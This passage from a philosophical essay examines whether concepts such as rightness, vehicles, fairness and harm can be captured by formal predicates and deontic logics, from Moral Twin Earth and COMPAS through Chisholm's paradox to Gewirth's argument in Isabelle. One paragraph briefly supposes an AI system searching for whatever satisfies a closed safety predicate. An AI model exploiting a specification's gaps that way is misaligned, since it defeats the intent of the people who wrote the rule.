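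Moral Twin Earth differs from Earth in what regulates praise and blame. Suppose that on Earth it is happiness, and on Moral Twin Earth it is a set of rules, one of which forbids punishing the innocent whatever the consequences. A mob will kill ten people unless a sheriff hangs an innocent man. The visitor from Earth says that hanging him is right, and the Twin Earther says that it isn't. According to the theory, both statements are true and the speakers only seem to disagree, as in the case of the lake. Horgan and Timmons think this is plainly wrong. The visitor and the Twin Earther disagree about whether to hang the man, and they would still disagree after each learned what regulates the other's words.

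Each planet in the story could have a formula for "right" that matches local usage perfectly. A proof assistant would find no contradiction between the two formulas, because they define different predicates. People from the two planets would still argue about the sheriff, but now about which formula to act on.

The argument depends on an intuition about when people disagree, which some philosophers doubt. Jorn Sonderholm argued in 2013 that the intuition is unreliable, and Horgan and Timmons dispute this in *Exploring Intuitions on Moral Twin Earth*. They had already answered David Copp, who looked for ways to defend the naturalist, in *Copping out on moral twin earth* (2000). *Good on Twin Earth* (2014) calls the argument mistaken but a serious challenge, which seems fair. *Goodness and Moral Twin Earth* gives an Aristotelian reply that resembles Peter Geach's reply to Moore. Geach held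 that "good" needs a noun to complete it. We can't say what makes a thing good until we know what kind of thing it is, but once we know that it is a knife, the question is much less open. This helps more with a formula for good knives than with one for good acts.

The argument has much less force in law. Driving on the left is lawful in Britain and unlawful in France, and a British and a French driver who know both codes have nothing left to disagree about. "Lawful" behaves like "water" on Putnam's two planets. Moral Twin Earth therefore gives reason to doubt Right(x), but not a formula for French traffic law.

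### Platitudes that fit more than one morality

A formaliser might define moral words together rather than one by one. She could collect the platitudes, the statements that everyone who understands moral words accepts, and let the words mean whatever makes all the platitudes true. Many formal systems work like this, with a few axioms that constrain several predicates at once.

In *The Moral Problem* (1994), the philosopher Michael Smith raised what he called the permutation problem, which he illustrated with colours. Many platitudes about colour relate one colour to another, such as that orange is more like red than like green. If we take out the colour words and keep only these relations, more than one assignment of properties to the words may fit. Smith thought that platitudes about morality might also fit more than one assignment.

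For example, suppose three people each have to choose between two acts: keeping a promise or breaking it, telling the truth or lying, and helping an injured stranger or walking past. Suppose also that the only platitude is that one act in each pair is right and the other is wrong. All 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 ways of labelling the acts satisfy this platitude. One of them matches ordinary morality, and another reverses it, so that people ought to break promises, lie and walk past injured strangers. Anything the formaliser proves from the platitude is true of both.

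She can fix this by adding platitudes that mention something besides right and wrong, such as "helping an injured stranger is right". Three of these cut the eight assignments to one. Then a fourth person is added, who can keep a promise only by walking past an injured stranger. The platitudes cover each act separately but not which to choose when they conflict, so two assignments fit again. If nearly everyone agrees that he should stop, she can add that as another platitude. But if the promise was to bring a sick man his medicine, people may disagree, and then she has no platitude to add.

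For a patient formaliser, the problem is therefore limited to the cases that people dispute. A program can search for questions that the axioms leave open by looking for two assignments that satisfy all the axioms but differ on some case.

### Vehicles in the park

A definition can also fail on cases that nobody has thought about. In *Verifiability* (1945), the philosopher Friedrich Waismann asked what we would say about a creature that looked and behaved like a cat but later grew to a gigantic size, or came back to life after dying. We have no rule for such a creature because nobody has needed one. Waismann called this possibility of unforeseen cases open texture. He distinguished it from the vagueness of a word like "pink", which we could remove by agreeing on exact shades. More exact rules don't remove open texture, because we can't list every unforeseen case in advance.

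H. L. A. Hart brought the idea into legal philosophy. His best-known example, in *The Concept of Law* (1961), is a rule that forbids vehicles in a park, which plainly covers a motor car but may or may not cover an electric toy car. Hart gave two reasons why such questions arise. Lawmakers can't foresee every combination of facts, and so they haven't fully settled what they want. A council that banned cars for the sake of peace and quiet has not decided how much quiet it would give up for a child's pleasure in a toy, so someone has to decide when the case comes up. Evidence can't settle that choice, though it could settle a factual question such as whether the toy's motor was running.

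Suppose the council's programmer writes: *Vehicle(x) holds if x has a motor and wheels and can carry a person.* This works as expected for cars, buses and motorbikes. But it also bans the electric wheelchair and the toy car, and it admits a 40-kilogram delivery robot because the robot carries parcels, not people. The formula returns an answer in all three cases without indicating that nobody had considered them. A park warden with the same rule on a notice board would probably stop to think about whether it should apply.

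Hart also held that a general word has a core of cases where nobody doubts that it applies, and this supports the best reply to open texture. The council can write a predicate for the core only, for example: *ClearlyBanned(x) holds if x is a private car, van, lorry or motorbike that somebody is driving along the park's paths.* The warden decides all other cases. Like the town's predicate for drivers, this one is one-sided, so it doesn't have to classify wheelchairs.

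Lon Fuller, a legal philosopher who disagreed with Hart, attacked the idea of a core in 1958. He imagined that local patriots mount a working truck from the Second World War on a pedestal in the park as a memorial. A truck is surely in the core of "vehicle", but hardly anybody would think the rule forbids this one, because the memorial doesn't conflict with the rule's purpose. Fuller's truck isn't a counterexample to ClearlyBanned, since nobody is driving it. But a father who drives his choking son across the park to a hospital is a counterexample, at least for people who think the rule was never meant to cover such a case.

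One-sided predicates reduce the problem but don't remove it. A lorry driver can satisfy the town's ClearlySafe predicate even if his lorry is leaking chlorine as it passes the school. The town didn't mention gas because no driver had ever brought any. It could add a clause about dangerous loads, but that wouldn't cover other dangers it hadn't foreseen.

This matters more when surprises are frequent or when someone benefits from them. A town that reviews 100 ordinary journeys a year will rarely meet a leaking tank, and it can check a few accepted journeys by hand. Relying on the same predicate to restrain a system that searches for whatever satisfies it would be much less safe. *The Specification Trap* (2025), a paper on AI alignment, attributes this weakness to closed specifications and does not claim that values can't be represented formally. Revising the definition regularly won't prevent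 surprises, but each one can do damage only until the next revision.

### Two formulas for a fair prediction

Where a term has open texture, a formula has no clear verdict to match. Fairness has the opposite problem. People have proposed several exact formulas for it, each supported by a good argument, and mathematicians have proved that in most situations nothing can satisfy them all.

In 2016 journalists at ProPublica examined COMPAS, a program that scores American defendants for their risk of reoffending. Among defendants who did not reoffend, black people were nearly twice as likely as white people to have a high-risk score. Northpointe, the company that made COMPAS, replied that a high-risk score was equally reliable for both groups. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, checked both claims on 6,150 defendants from Broward County, Florida. Both held, and she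 explained why. Her argument uses these quantities, each measured separately in each group:

- The base rate, *p*, is the share of people who reoffend.
- The positive predictive value, PPV, is the share of high-risk labels that turn out to be correct.
- The false positive rate, FPR, is the share of non-reoffenders who get a high-risk label.
- The false negative rate, FNR, is the share of reoffenders who get a low-risk label.

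Northpointe's standard, which Chouldechova calls predictive parity, requires an equal positive predictive value in both groups. Calibration is a similar standard for scores instead of yes-or-no labels. It requires that people with the same score reoffend equally often in both groups. ProPublica's standard, error-rate balance, requires equal false positive rates and equal false negative rates.

Take a group of *N* people. Of these, *pN* reoffend, and the program gives a high-risk label to a share 1 − FNR of them, so there are *pN*(1 − FNR) correct high-risk labels. If the PPV is 0.7, there are 3 wrong labels for every 7 correct ones, and in general there are (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong labels for each correct one. Dividing the number of wrong labels by the (1 − *p*)*N* people who don't reoffend gives the false positive rate:

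FPR = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

If the PPV and the FNR are the same in both groups, the last two factors are too. The false positive rates can then be equal only if the base rates are equal, unless one of those two factors is 0. This happens if the program's high-risk labels are never wrong or if it gives no reoffender a high-risk label.

Suppose each group has 1,000 people, the PPV is 0.7 and the FNR is 0.3, and the base rates are 0.5 and 0.3.

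| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People who reoffend | 500 | 300 |
| Reoffenders with a high-risk label | 350 | 210 |
| Non-reoffenders with a high-risk label | 150 | 90 |
| PPV | 350 of 500, or 0.70 | 210 of 300, or 0.70 |
| FNR | 150 of 500, or 0.30 | 90 of 300, or 0.30 |
| FPR | 150 of 500, or 0.30 | 90 of 700, or about 0.13 |

Although a high-risk label is equally reliable in both groups, a harmless person in group A is more than twice as likely to get one as a harmless person in group B. In the COMPAS data, the base rates were 51 per cent for black defendants and 39 per cent for white defendants.

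The program's owner can equalise the false positive rates, but this makes the program worse in another way. If she lowers group A's rate to 0.13 and keeps the PPV at 0.7, the formula gives an FNR of 0.7, so the program misses 350 of the 500 reoffenders in group A. Chouldechova got about the same FNR for black defendants when she did this calculation on the real data. If the owner instead raises group B's rate to 0.30 and keeps its FNR, she gives high-risk labels to 210 people who won't reoffend, and the PPV in group B falls to 0.5.

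Chouldechova thinks unequal PPVs may be the best choice, at least in some cases. One way to do this is to use a different cutoff for each group. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI (2026)* gives an example with the same two base rates, where lowering group B's cutoff to 0.30 makes both groups' false positive rates about 27 per cent. Two people with the same score can then get different labels because of their group, which many people would also call unfair.

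Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores. They required calibration within each group, the same average score *x* for non-reoffenders in both groups, and the same average score *y* for reoffenders in both groups. If a fraction *p* of the *N* people in a group reoffend, calibrated scores for that group add up to *pN*. So (1 − *p*)*Nx* + *pNy* = *pN*, which simplifies to *x* = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − *y*). If *x* and *y* are the same in both groups but *p* isn't, the only solution is *y* = 1 and *x* = 0, which means the score predicts perfectly who reoffends.

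Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that even approximately meeting all three conditions requires nearly perfect prediction or nearly equal base rates. The theorem applies however the scores are produced, so a panel of experienced judges would face the same conflict.

Matsui Smola and Smola (2026) go further in *The Pokémon Theorem*, proving that if two groups differ at all in their data, a model can pass any finite checklist of fairness criteria and still violate another one. The proof treats each criterion as a direction in which to look for a difference between the groups, and finitely many directions always leave others unchecked. But the theorem counts any difference between the groups' data as a possible unfairness. If the data include shoe size, for example, some criterion will detect that men have bigger feet, which few people would consider unfair. The theorem shows that a finite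 checklist can't certify that groups are identical, but it doesn't show that a checklist can't certify fair treatment. It also leaves out definitions of fairness that concern individuals or causes.

### Letting the purpose choose

Despite these results, one of the formulas may still be right for a particular decision. Loi, Herlitz and Heidari (2023) propose a way to find out which in *Fair equality of chances for prediction-based decisions*. They ask what benefits or harms people, and what justifies treating them differently. In their view, a fair procedure gives equally deserving people the same expected benefit regardless of their race, religion or any other group membership that matters widely in social life.

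They apply this to a city that gives cash to families to keep children in school. The cash is the benefit, and it is justified if the child would otherwise leave early. Fairness therefore requires error-rate balance: among children who would leave early, the chance of getting the cash should be the same for every race, and likewise among children who would stay. In their second example, a company lets amateurs drive a Formula 1 car and, for safety, admits only those with a good enough prediction. Here the outcome on the track is the benefit or harm, and the company's decision justifies differences in it. Fairness then requires something like predictive parity, because a recommendation to drive should be equally trustworthy for everyone.

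The reply is a good one, but it depends on a separate view about who deserves what. In the case of COMPAS, someone who thinks that only a person's actual future crimes could justify detention will favour error-rate balance. The argument for error-rate balance fails if a judge can act only on the risk as it appears today. Loi and colleagues expect that in most cases their principle will require neither formula. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) adds that the law and people's own sense of fairness also affect the choice, and that it matters whether the gap between groups is measured as a difference or a ratio. False positive rates of 30 and 13 per cent are 17 points apart, and rates of 3 and 1.3 per cent are less than 2 points apart, but both pairs have the same ratio.

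A bolder reply is that most of the formulas are not requirements of fairness. Hedden (2021), in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, imagines people who are each given a coin at random, labelled with its true chance of landing heads, and then assigned at random to one of two rooms. A program predicts heads for every coin labelled above 0.5. Room A has 12 coins labelled 0.75 and 8 labelled 0.125. Room B has 10 labelled 0.6 and 10 labelled 0.4. If the coins land heads in exactly the proportions on their labels, each room has 10 heads and 10 tails. Room A then has a false positive rate of 30 per cent, a false negative rate of 10 per cent and a PPV of 75 per cent. In room B the figures are 40, 40 and 60 per cent.

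The program treats everyone alike, and no better one is possible. It still violates ten of the eleven criteria Hedden lists, all except calibration. The base rates in the two rooms are equal, so the example also shows that equal base rates don't guarantee that a program will satisfy all the criteria together, though they make it possible.

Hedden's argument is strong against the claim that error-rate balance is necessary for fairness everywhere, but weaker against a narrower claim. Loi and colleagues can accept his example because their principle covers only socially salient groups, and people have not suffered for being in room A. In a summary for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, critics of Hedden argue similarly that the criteria may still be necessary for some of the most widely used decision systems.

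Equal base rates or perfect prediction would also end the conflict, but a programmer cannot arrange either. The measured base rates may also be inaccurate. Chouldechova notes that her data record who was caught, rather than who reoffended. In 2015 the American police cleared 46 per cent of violent crimes and 19.4 per cent of property crimes. If the police are more likely to catch reoffenders in one group, some of the gap between 51 and 39 per cent is due to policing. This is a problem of designation, like the clinic's injury form, and a better formula for fairness would not solve it.

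### Young's theorem about harm

Young (2025), in *What is Harm?*, claims to prove that nobody can completely specify harm for an AI system. The setting has four parts. There is a set of possible cases, and a ground truth, *O*, labels each case harmful or not harmful. A specification has rules that also label the cases, and *I* stands for the information the specification contains. Finally, the ground truth is external to the specification, meaning that harm is defined somewhere else. The theorem is that the mutual information between *O* and *I* is always strictly less than the entropy of *O*:

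I(*O*; *I*) < H(*O*)

The entropy H(*O*) measures, in bits, how uncertain we are about whether a case is harmful before we consult anything. If the theorem is right, no specification removes all of that uncertainty.

In the proof sketch, a perfect specification would fully determine *O*. But *O* is external, so it contains information that is not in *I*. Therefore, no specification is perfect.

The argument depends on its first step, which doesn't follow from the assumption. A town council sets a speed limit of 50 km/h, and a programmer writes the formula "speed > 50". The limit is external to the formula, since the council defined it and could have chosen 40. If half the journeys broke the limit, H(*O*) is 1 bit, and the formula labels every journey correctly, so the mutual information is also 1 bit. A formula can therefore exactly match something defined outside it. The example would fail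 only if "external" meant that no specification could determine the ground truth, but then the premise would already contain the conclusion.

The inequality also fails in the trivial case where nothing in the set of cases is harmful, because H(*O*) is then 0 and mutual information can't be less than 0.

Young offers a way to test the claim with data. If people label 1,000 medical triage scenarios and the labels have an entropy of 0.8 bits, while a system's predictions share only 0.4 bits of information with them, the system falls short of perfect alignment. This would not show whether other systems do too. The inequality that Young proposes to test also uses "≤" instead of "<", and in that form it holds for any two variables, so no measurement could refute it. Entropy is also a poor measure of disagreement, since the labels have a full bit of entropy when everyone agrees on which scenarios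 are harmful and exactly half of them are.

Young's discussion of ambiguity is more persuasive than the theorem. If a triage system must choose between five patients with moderate injuries and one with a severe injury, "minimise harm" could mean reducing the total or sparing the person who is worst off. Young proposes to measure such ambiguity by the entropy of a word's possible meanings. The triage example shows that "harm" may express several target notions, and a definition that captures one of them exactly still misses the others. The conflict between fairness formulas supported the same conclusion without a new theorem.

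Ambiguity also makes the theorem hard to apply, because the theorem requires a single ground truth. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) objects that alignment presumes a stable and identifiable set of human values. If no such set exists, there is no *O*, so H(*O*) is undefined and a specification cannot fall short of it.

Even a sound version of the theorem would only rule out a complete specification. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) makes the general point that an incomplete specification isn't necessarily unsafe, since safety depends on the task and on what the system can do. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) offers a formal definition of harm only as a starting point. The definition compares what happens to a person with a default, the normal level of well-being in the situation. Whether the city harmed the baker then depends on whether the normal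 situation includes an open street.

The theorem's limits are clearest for one-sided predicates, which may reject safe cases but never accept unsafe ones. Suppose that a town has 100 journeys and everybody agrees which 80 were safe. A cautious predicate accepts 40 journeys, all of them safe. A bold one accepts 80, of which 79 were safe, and rejects the other safe journey. Young measures the quality of a specification by the ratio I(*O*; *I*)/H(*O*) and calls a system with a lower ratio more dangerous. The ratio is about 0.24 for the cautious predicate and 0.81 for the bold one. The cautious predicate is incomplete, as the theorem says it must be, and rejects half of the safe journeys. By Young's measure it is the more dangerous of the two, although it never approves an unsafe journey and the bold one does.

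## The view that formula and judgement should be adjusted to each other

NoHarm implies that the cyclist's rescuer harmed her when he broke her wrist. The city can treat this as a mistake in the formula and add an exception for rescues, or it can keep the formula and change its judgement of the case, accepting that he harmed her but was right to. To choose, it would look at how each change affects other cases. For example, an exception for anyone who means well would also cover a worker who breaks a sleeping man's arm to save him from a wall that was never going to fall.

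People who repeatedly adjust their general principles and particular judgements to each other, changing whichever they have less reason to keep, may eventually bring the two into agreement. Philosophers call that state reflective equilibrium. On this view, a formal predicate captures its target notion if people still accept it after these adjustments, which may also change the notion.

### Goodman's rules and Rawls's principles

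In *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955), the philosopher Nelson Goodman described how people justify rules of inference by adjusting the rules and particular inferences to each other. We amend a rule if it permits an inference we refuse to accept, and give up an inference if it breaks a rule we refuse to amend. Goodman admitted that this is a circle but thought it a virtuous one.

Suppose a woman adopts the rule that whatever held in every case so far will hold in the next one. She meets three men in a room, and all are third sons. Her rule implies that the fourth man is probably a third son too, which is silly, so she amends the rule. Logicians have also done the reverse and given up a judgement to keep a rule. For about two thousand years, most of them accepted that "everyone on the list consented" implies "someone on the list consented". Modern logicians rejected this because it fails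 for an empty list, and they had good reasons to keep a rule for "every" that makes the first statement true of an empty list.

John Rawls gave reflective equilibrium its name and applied it to moral principles in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). He set aside judgements that people make hesitantly, when they are upset or frightened, or when they stand to gain from the answer. He expected any acceptable principle to fit the very firm judgements that remained, such as that racial discrimination is unjust, but he treated even these as provisional.

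Agreement between formula and judgement is suspect as validation when either can be changed to produce it. De Millo and colleagues distrusted the agreement between a program and its specification for the same reason. The agreement is better evidence only if there was a reason for each change other than making the two agree. The city, for example, should be able to give a reason for changing its mind about the cyclist other than that it was easier to keep the formula.

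### Chisholm's four sentences

In 1963 the philosopher Roderick Chisholm published a small test for formal theories of obligation. It consists of four sentences about a man, whom we can call Jones:

1. Jones ought to help his neighbours.
2. If he helps them, he ought to tell them he is coming.
3. If he does not help them, he ought not to tell them he is coming.
4. He does not help them.

We judge very firmly that these four sentences could all be true together, since people often fail to help, and that none of them follows from the others, since whether Jones should phone if he stays at home is a different question from whether he should go.

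Standard deontic logic is the simplest formal logic of obligation. It adds an operator O to ordinary logic, and O *p* means that *p* ought to be the case. Benzmüller, Parent and van der Torre (2019), in *Designing Normative Theories for Ethical and Legal Reasoning*, give its principles:

- If O(*p* → *q*) and O *p*, then O *q*. The arrow means "if … then".
- O *p* and O ¬*p* are never both true. The sign ¬ means "not".
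- Every theorem of the logic ought to be the case.

Let *h* stand for "Jones helps" and *t* for "Jones tells them he is coming". A natural translation of the four sentences is O *h*, O(*h* → *t*), ¬*h* → O ¬*t*, and ¬*h*. From O(*h* → *t*) and O *h* we get O *t*, so Jones ought to tell them. From ¬*h* → O ¬*t* and ¬*h* we get O ¬*t*, so he ought not to tell them. The logic does not allow both, so the four translated sentences are inconsistent and anything follows from them.

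The translation puts O outside one conditional and inside the other, so a formaliser might try to put it in the same place in both. If she writes sentence 2 as *h* → O *t*, it follows from ¬*h* alone, because a conditional with a false "if" part is true. The same rule would make it true that if Jones helps his neighbours, he ought to burn their house down. If she writes sentence 3 as O(¬*h* → ¬*t*), it follows from O *h*. The formula *h* → (¬*h* → ¬*t*) is a theorem, so it ought to be the case, and together with O *h* it gives O(¬*h* → ¬*t*).

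| Sentence 2 | Sentence 3 | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| O(*h* → *t*) | ¬*h* → O ¬*t* | The four sentences contradict each other |
| *h* → O *t* | ¬*h* → O ¬*t* | Sentence 2 follows from sentence 4 |
| O(*h* → *t*) | O(¬*h* → ¬*t*) | Sentence 3 follows from sentence 1 |
| *h* → O *t* | O(¬*h* → ¬*t*) | Both of these things happen |

A defender of standard deontic logic could give up the judgements instead and conclude that the English sentences really are contradictory. Hardly anyone has done so. People often break their obligations and still have to ask what they ought to do next, and much of the law consists of answers to that question.

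### Obligation with a condition

Most logicians who took Chisholm's test seriously changed the logic. Dyadic deontic logic has an operator with two places, O(*q* / *p*), which means *q* ought to be the case given *p*. Benzmüller and colleagues describe a version by Lennart Åqvist, called system E. It compares possible worlds, which are complete ways things could be, by how good they are. O(*q* / *p*) is true if *q* holds in all the best worlds where *p* holds. If the obligation has no condition, *q* must hold in all the best worlds overall.

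For Jones, four worlds matter, and the following order from best to worst makes his obligations come out right:

1. He helps and tells them.
2. He helps without telling them.
3. He stays at home and tells them nothing.
4. He tells them he is coming and stays at home.

In the best world he helps, so O *h* is true. In the best world where he helps, he tells them, so O(*t* / *h*) is true. In the best world where he doesn't help, he tells them nothing, so O(¬*t* / ¬*h*) is true. The actual world can be either of the two worst worlds, which makes ¬*h* true without contradiction. The sentences are also independent. Swapping the two worst worlds makes only sentence 3 false, swapping the two best makes only sentence 2 false, and moving the third world to the top makes only sentence 1 false.

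A drawback of this solution is that if Jones ought not to tell his neighbours when he stays at home, and he does stay at home, system E still does not let us conclude that he ought not to tell them. It still gives the unconditional obligation O *t*, because he tells them in the best world. José Carmo and Andrew Jones designed a different dyadic logic that separates what ideally ought to be the case from what ought to be the case given the options still open. In their logic, once it is settled that Jones will stay at home, but he could still either tell them or not, he actually ought not to tell them.

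Benzmüller and colleagues found the structure of Chisholm's sentences in data protection. Under the GDPR, a company must process personal data lawfully and must erase any data it has processed unlawfully. In their example, an agreement with a customer also obliges the company to keep lawfully processed data, and the company has processed Peter's data unlawfully. When they encoded this in Isabelle with standard deontic logic, the provers derived a contradiction within a few milliseconds, and from it an obligation to kill somebody called Mary.

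They then encoded the example in system E and ran Nitpick, a program that searches for small models, meaning example situations that make a set of formulas true. Nitpick found a model of all the rules and facts together, and another in which nobody is obliged to kill Mary. But a company's lawyer would want to know whether to erase Peter's data. If she asks without a condition, the encoding implies that the company ought to keep the data, because in the best worlds it processed them lawfully. The encoding gives a duty to erase only if she includes the breach in the condition.

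### Computational hermeneutics

Logicians took years to work through Chisholm's test by hand. Provers and model finders now run such tests in seconds, and Fuenmayor and Benzmüller (2019), in *A Computational-Hermeneutic Approach for Conceptual Explicitation*, built a procedure around them for formalising arguments. They call it computational hermeneutics, after the theory of interpretation:

1. The formaliser writes a rough version of the argument's premises and conclusion in a proof assistant.
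2. She checks with provers and model finders whether the conclusion follows, whether the premises can all be true together, whether the argument is circular, and whether any premise is idle, meaning that the conclusion follows without it.
3. She adds, removes or rewrites premises, definitions or even rules of the logic, and runs the checks again.
4. She keeps the formulas that serve well across several arguments as "meaning postulates", which are axioms that fix how the terms relate to each other.

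A countermodel is especially useful in this process because the formaliser can ask whether the situation it describes is possible. If it is, the argument needs another premise. If it isn't, her formulas have probably missed part of what the words mean.

Since many formalisations pass these checks, Fuenmayor and Benzmüller take two further criteria from the logicians Jaroslav Peregrin and Vladimír Svoboda. A formalisation is reliable if it never makes an intuitively bad argument valid. The formula *h* → O *t* fails because it allows the inference from "Jones does not help" to "if Jones helps, he ought to tell them". A formalisation is more ambitious the more good arguments it makes valid. Replacing every sentence with its own letter would be reliable, but it would make almost no good argument valid. The two criteria correspond to the two errors of a predicate, wrong acceptance and wrong rejection.

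Arguments in a debate also attack and support each other, so the formaliser prefers versions in which an argument meant to refute another does refute it.

Fuenmayor and Benzmüller tried the procedure on an argument by the philosopher E. J. Lowe that a necessary, concrete being exists. Roughly, Lowe argued that some abstract beings exist necessarily, that abstract beings depend on something independent, and that nothing contingent can explain why a necessary being exists. Nitpick found a countermodel to the first version. The argument became valid in the second of seven rounds, and they used the rest to make it simpler and philosophically better. The last version had four premises, down from seven, and used a weaker logic.

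Some words had changed their meaning by then. A "necessary" being was at first one that exists in every possible world, and in the end one that is abstract or concrete in every possible world. Explaining a being came to mean being what it depends on. A follower of Lowe might reject either change, and the validity of the final argument would not answer that objection.

The last consistency check shows how easily a test can succeed for the wrong reason. In this logic, something is necessary if it holds in every world that counts as possible from the current one. Nitpick's model contains one being and two worlds, and no world counts as possible from either of them. Every statement that begins with "necessarily" is therefore vacuously true, so the one being is both necessarily abstract and necessarily concrete. The model does show that the axioms are consistent, and a better one is easy to build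 by hand. It needs only a single world that counts as possible from itself and contains a number and a concrete being that the number depends on. But a reviewer who saw only the message that Nitpick had found a model would not know that necessity was trivial in it.

Fuenmayor and Benzmüller concede that a computer cannot check a theory directly against an unspoken idea. It can only work out the theory's consequences, which people then accept or reject.

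### LogiKEy

Computational hermeneutics concerns one argument, or one debate, at a time. LogiKEy, the framework that Benzmüller and colleagues propose, extends the same approach to whole systems of rules, mainly to govern autonomous systems. It has three layers:

- The bottom layer contains logics, such as system E or Carmo and Jones's logic, and combinations of them.
- The middle layer contains ethical and legal theories written in those logics, such as the data protection rules.
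- The top layer contains applications, for example a component that checks a smart home's planned actions against the rules before it carries them out.

Work on a higher layer can force changes lower down, as when the data protection example led to a different logic. Such changes are practical because LogiKEy translates every logic into a single more expressive one, higher-order logic, which Isabelle already supports. For instance, O(*q* / *p*) becomes the statement that *q* holds in all the best worlds where *p* holds, meaning those at least as good as every other world where *p* holds. The translation of system E takes about 30 lines. Its designers proved that a formula is valid in system E if and only if its translation is valid in higher-order logic. Whether system E describes obligation correctly still has to be checked with tests like Chisholm's.

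The tools also have limits. Nitpick looks only for finite models, so it was no help with a logic of action and time that requires infinite ones. Rules may be consistent even if it finds no model. Benzmüller and colleagues write that their method "does not eliminate the open-texture challenge", though it lets experts explore different readings of a vague term and see what follows from each.

### Gewirth's principle in Isabelle

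The most ambitious test of this approach on a moral theory concerns Alan Gewirth's Principle of Generic Consistency. Gewirth, an American philosopher, claimed that anyone who acts at all must accept, on pain of contradiction, that every agent has a right to freedom and well-being. His argument is in the first person, and its main steps are these:

1. I act voluntarily for some purpose.
2. That purpose is good, at least in the sense that I value it.
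3. I need freedom and well-being to achieve any purpose whatever.
4. So my freedom and well-being are necessary goods for me.
5. So I have a claim right to them, which means a right that puts duties on others.
6. So every agent has a claim right to freedom and well-being.

Fuenmayor and Benzmüller (2018), in *Formalisation and Evaluation of Alan Gewirth's Proof*, encoded this argument in Isabelle. They combined Carmo and Jones's logic, which Lavanya Singh later used for Kant's ethics, with David Kaplan's logic of words like "I". Their predicates express that an agent acts on a purpose, that something is good for her, and that she needs something for a purpose. A person has a claim right to something if, ideally, nobody ought to interfere with her having it. In the 2018 version, each agent could conclude that she has the right. In 2019 they added a proof that each agent must grant it to all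 the others.

The argument was not valid as it stood. *Theory GewirthArgument*, the commented source file, shows which premises they added to fill the gaps:

- Whoever is an agent from one person's perspective is an agent from everyone's.
- If something is possible, then it ought to be the case, given that it is necessarily good for the agent.
- If something ought to be the case, then it ought to be possible.
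- Someone interferes with a state of affairs exactly if that state is not possible in any situation still open.

With these premises, Isabelle accepts the proof, and Nitpick finds a model of all the axioms. *Harnessing Higher-Order (Meta-)Logic to Represent and Reason with Complex Ethical Theories* (Fuenmayor and Benzmüller, 2019) rightly counts uncovering these premises as a success for the method. Gewirth's text even supports the premise about what ought to be possible, but the added premises need validating too.

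The premise about interference is doubtful, since it implies that if an earthquake makes it impossible for a man to be well, somebody is interfering with him. The proof seems to need this consequence, because Carmo and Jones's logic lets a reasoner replace an obligatory thing with an equivalent one, but not with something that merely follows from it.

The premise about goodness has a worse problem, which the checks did not detect. In Carmo and Jones's logic, a thing can be obligatory given a condition only if both hold together in some world. The condition here is that the thing is necessarily good for the agent. If the formula for this condition is true in one world, it is true in all of them. The premise therefore implies that everything possible *is* necessarily good for everyone.

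As a result, the published proof doesn't use the steps that are supposed to carry Gewirth's argument. It derives that I have a good purpose from the premise about goodness, and no later line uses the fact that I act or that I value what I act for. The axioms give the same right to individuals that never act, so the first step is an unused premise of the kind that computational hermeneutics is supposed to remove. The axioms also imply that each person could lack freedom and well-being, and the same inferences then prove that everyone has a claim right to lack them. The axioms are still consistent because Carmo and Jones's logic allows conflicting obligations, which is why Nitpick could find a model.

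The premise needs a small repair. It should apply only to things that are in fact necessarily good for the agent, so that it no longer implies by itself that anything is good. The right to lack freedom and well-being then no longer follows, but the proof still works. I act, and whoever is an agent from one perspective is an agent from all of them, so I have a good purpose from every perspective. I need freedom and well-being for that purpose, so they are necessarily good for me, and the rest of the proof is unchanged.

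Even the repaired proof shows only that anyone who accepts the premises must accept the conclusion, and Fuenmayor and Benzmüller say that they did not aim to defend Gewirth. Beyleveld, one of the main defenders of Gewirth's claim, reports in *The principle of generic consistency as the supreme principle of human rights* (2012) that it met "widespread scepticism". Alasdair MacIntyre, for example, objected in *After Virtue* (1981) that needing something is very different from having a right to it. In the formalisation, the step from need to right depends on the added premises about goodness, possibility and interference. A critic like MacIntyre can now name the premise he rejects, which is a real gain from formalising the argument.

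### Prejudice and disagreement

Richard Brandt argued in 1979 that making a set of beliefs coherent gives no reason to accept them unless some were credible to begin with. Otherwise, he thought, the method only reshuffles prejudices. In 1980 Stephen Stich and Richard Nisbett gave an example from reasoning. Many gamblers believe that black is due after a run of reds, and some would accept the general rule behind this belief if they thought about it. Their rule and judgements would then agree, although both would be wrong.

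Computational hermeneutics is open to this objection because it assumes that the argument under study is valid and then looks for premises that make it so. Fuenmayor and Benzmüller mention eugenicist arguments, some of which may succeed only if human races exist. Their procedure would supply that premise. They reply, fairly, that stating the premise makes it easier to attack, but somebody still has to attack it.

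Norman Daniels gave a more general reply in 1979. He distinguished a narrow equilibrium, between principles and judgements only, from a wide one that also includes background theories, for example about what people are like or how societies work. People must have reasons to accept these theories that do not depend on the judgements in question. The gamblers' equilibrium is narrow, and they would have to revise it if they took into account probability theory or a casino's record of what came up after runs of reds.

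This reply is strong if the disputed judgement depends on facts. Suppose everyone on the town's panel drives and thinks it safe to pass a cyclist with 30 centimetres to spare. Hospital records could show that they are wrong. But no record shows whether the nurse's patients excused her speed, so in her case a wide equilibrium may contain little that checks the panel's first opinion.

The nurse's case also raises the other common objection, which Peter Singer made in 1974. If a moral theory is valid because it fits our considered judgements, then different theories are valid for people whose judgements differ. Half of the panel could build a coherent set of principles in which emergencies excuse speeding, and the other half could build one in which they don't, and neither half would have an inconsistency left to fix. Rawls left open whether different people would reach the same equilibrium.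 Daniels hoped that disputes would be easier to settle once people traced them to their background theories. This sometimes happens, but nobody has shown that it always does.

But validating a formula may not require everybody to agree. In law, a legislature or a court often has the authority to decide whose judgement the formula should fit. If nobody has this authority, the town can fall back on its one-sided predicates, which settle only the journeys that every group agrees about. This works as long as the groups agree about many journeys and the panel includes the people who would have disagreed, but the town's panel left out some of them, such as the children on the pavement.

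## The view that safety proofs should avoid defining human values

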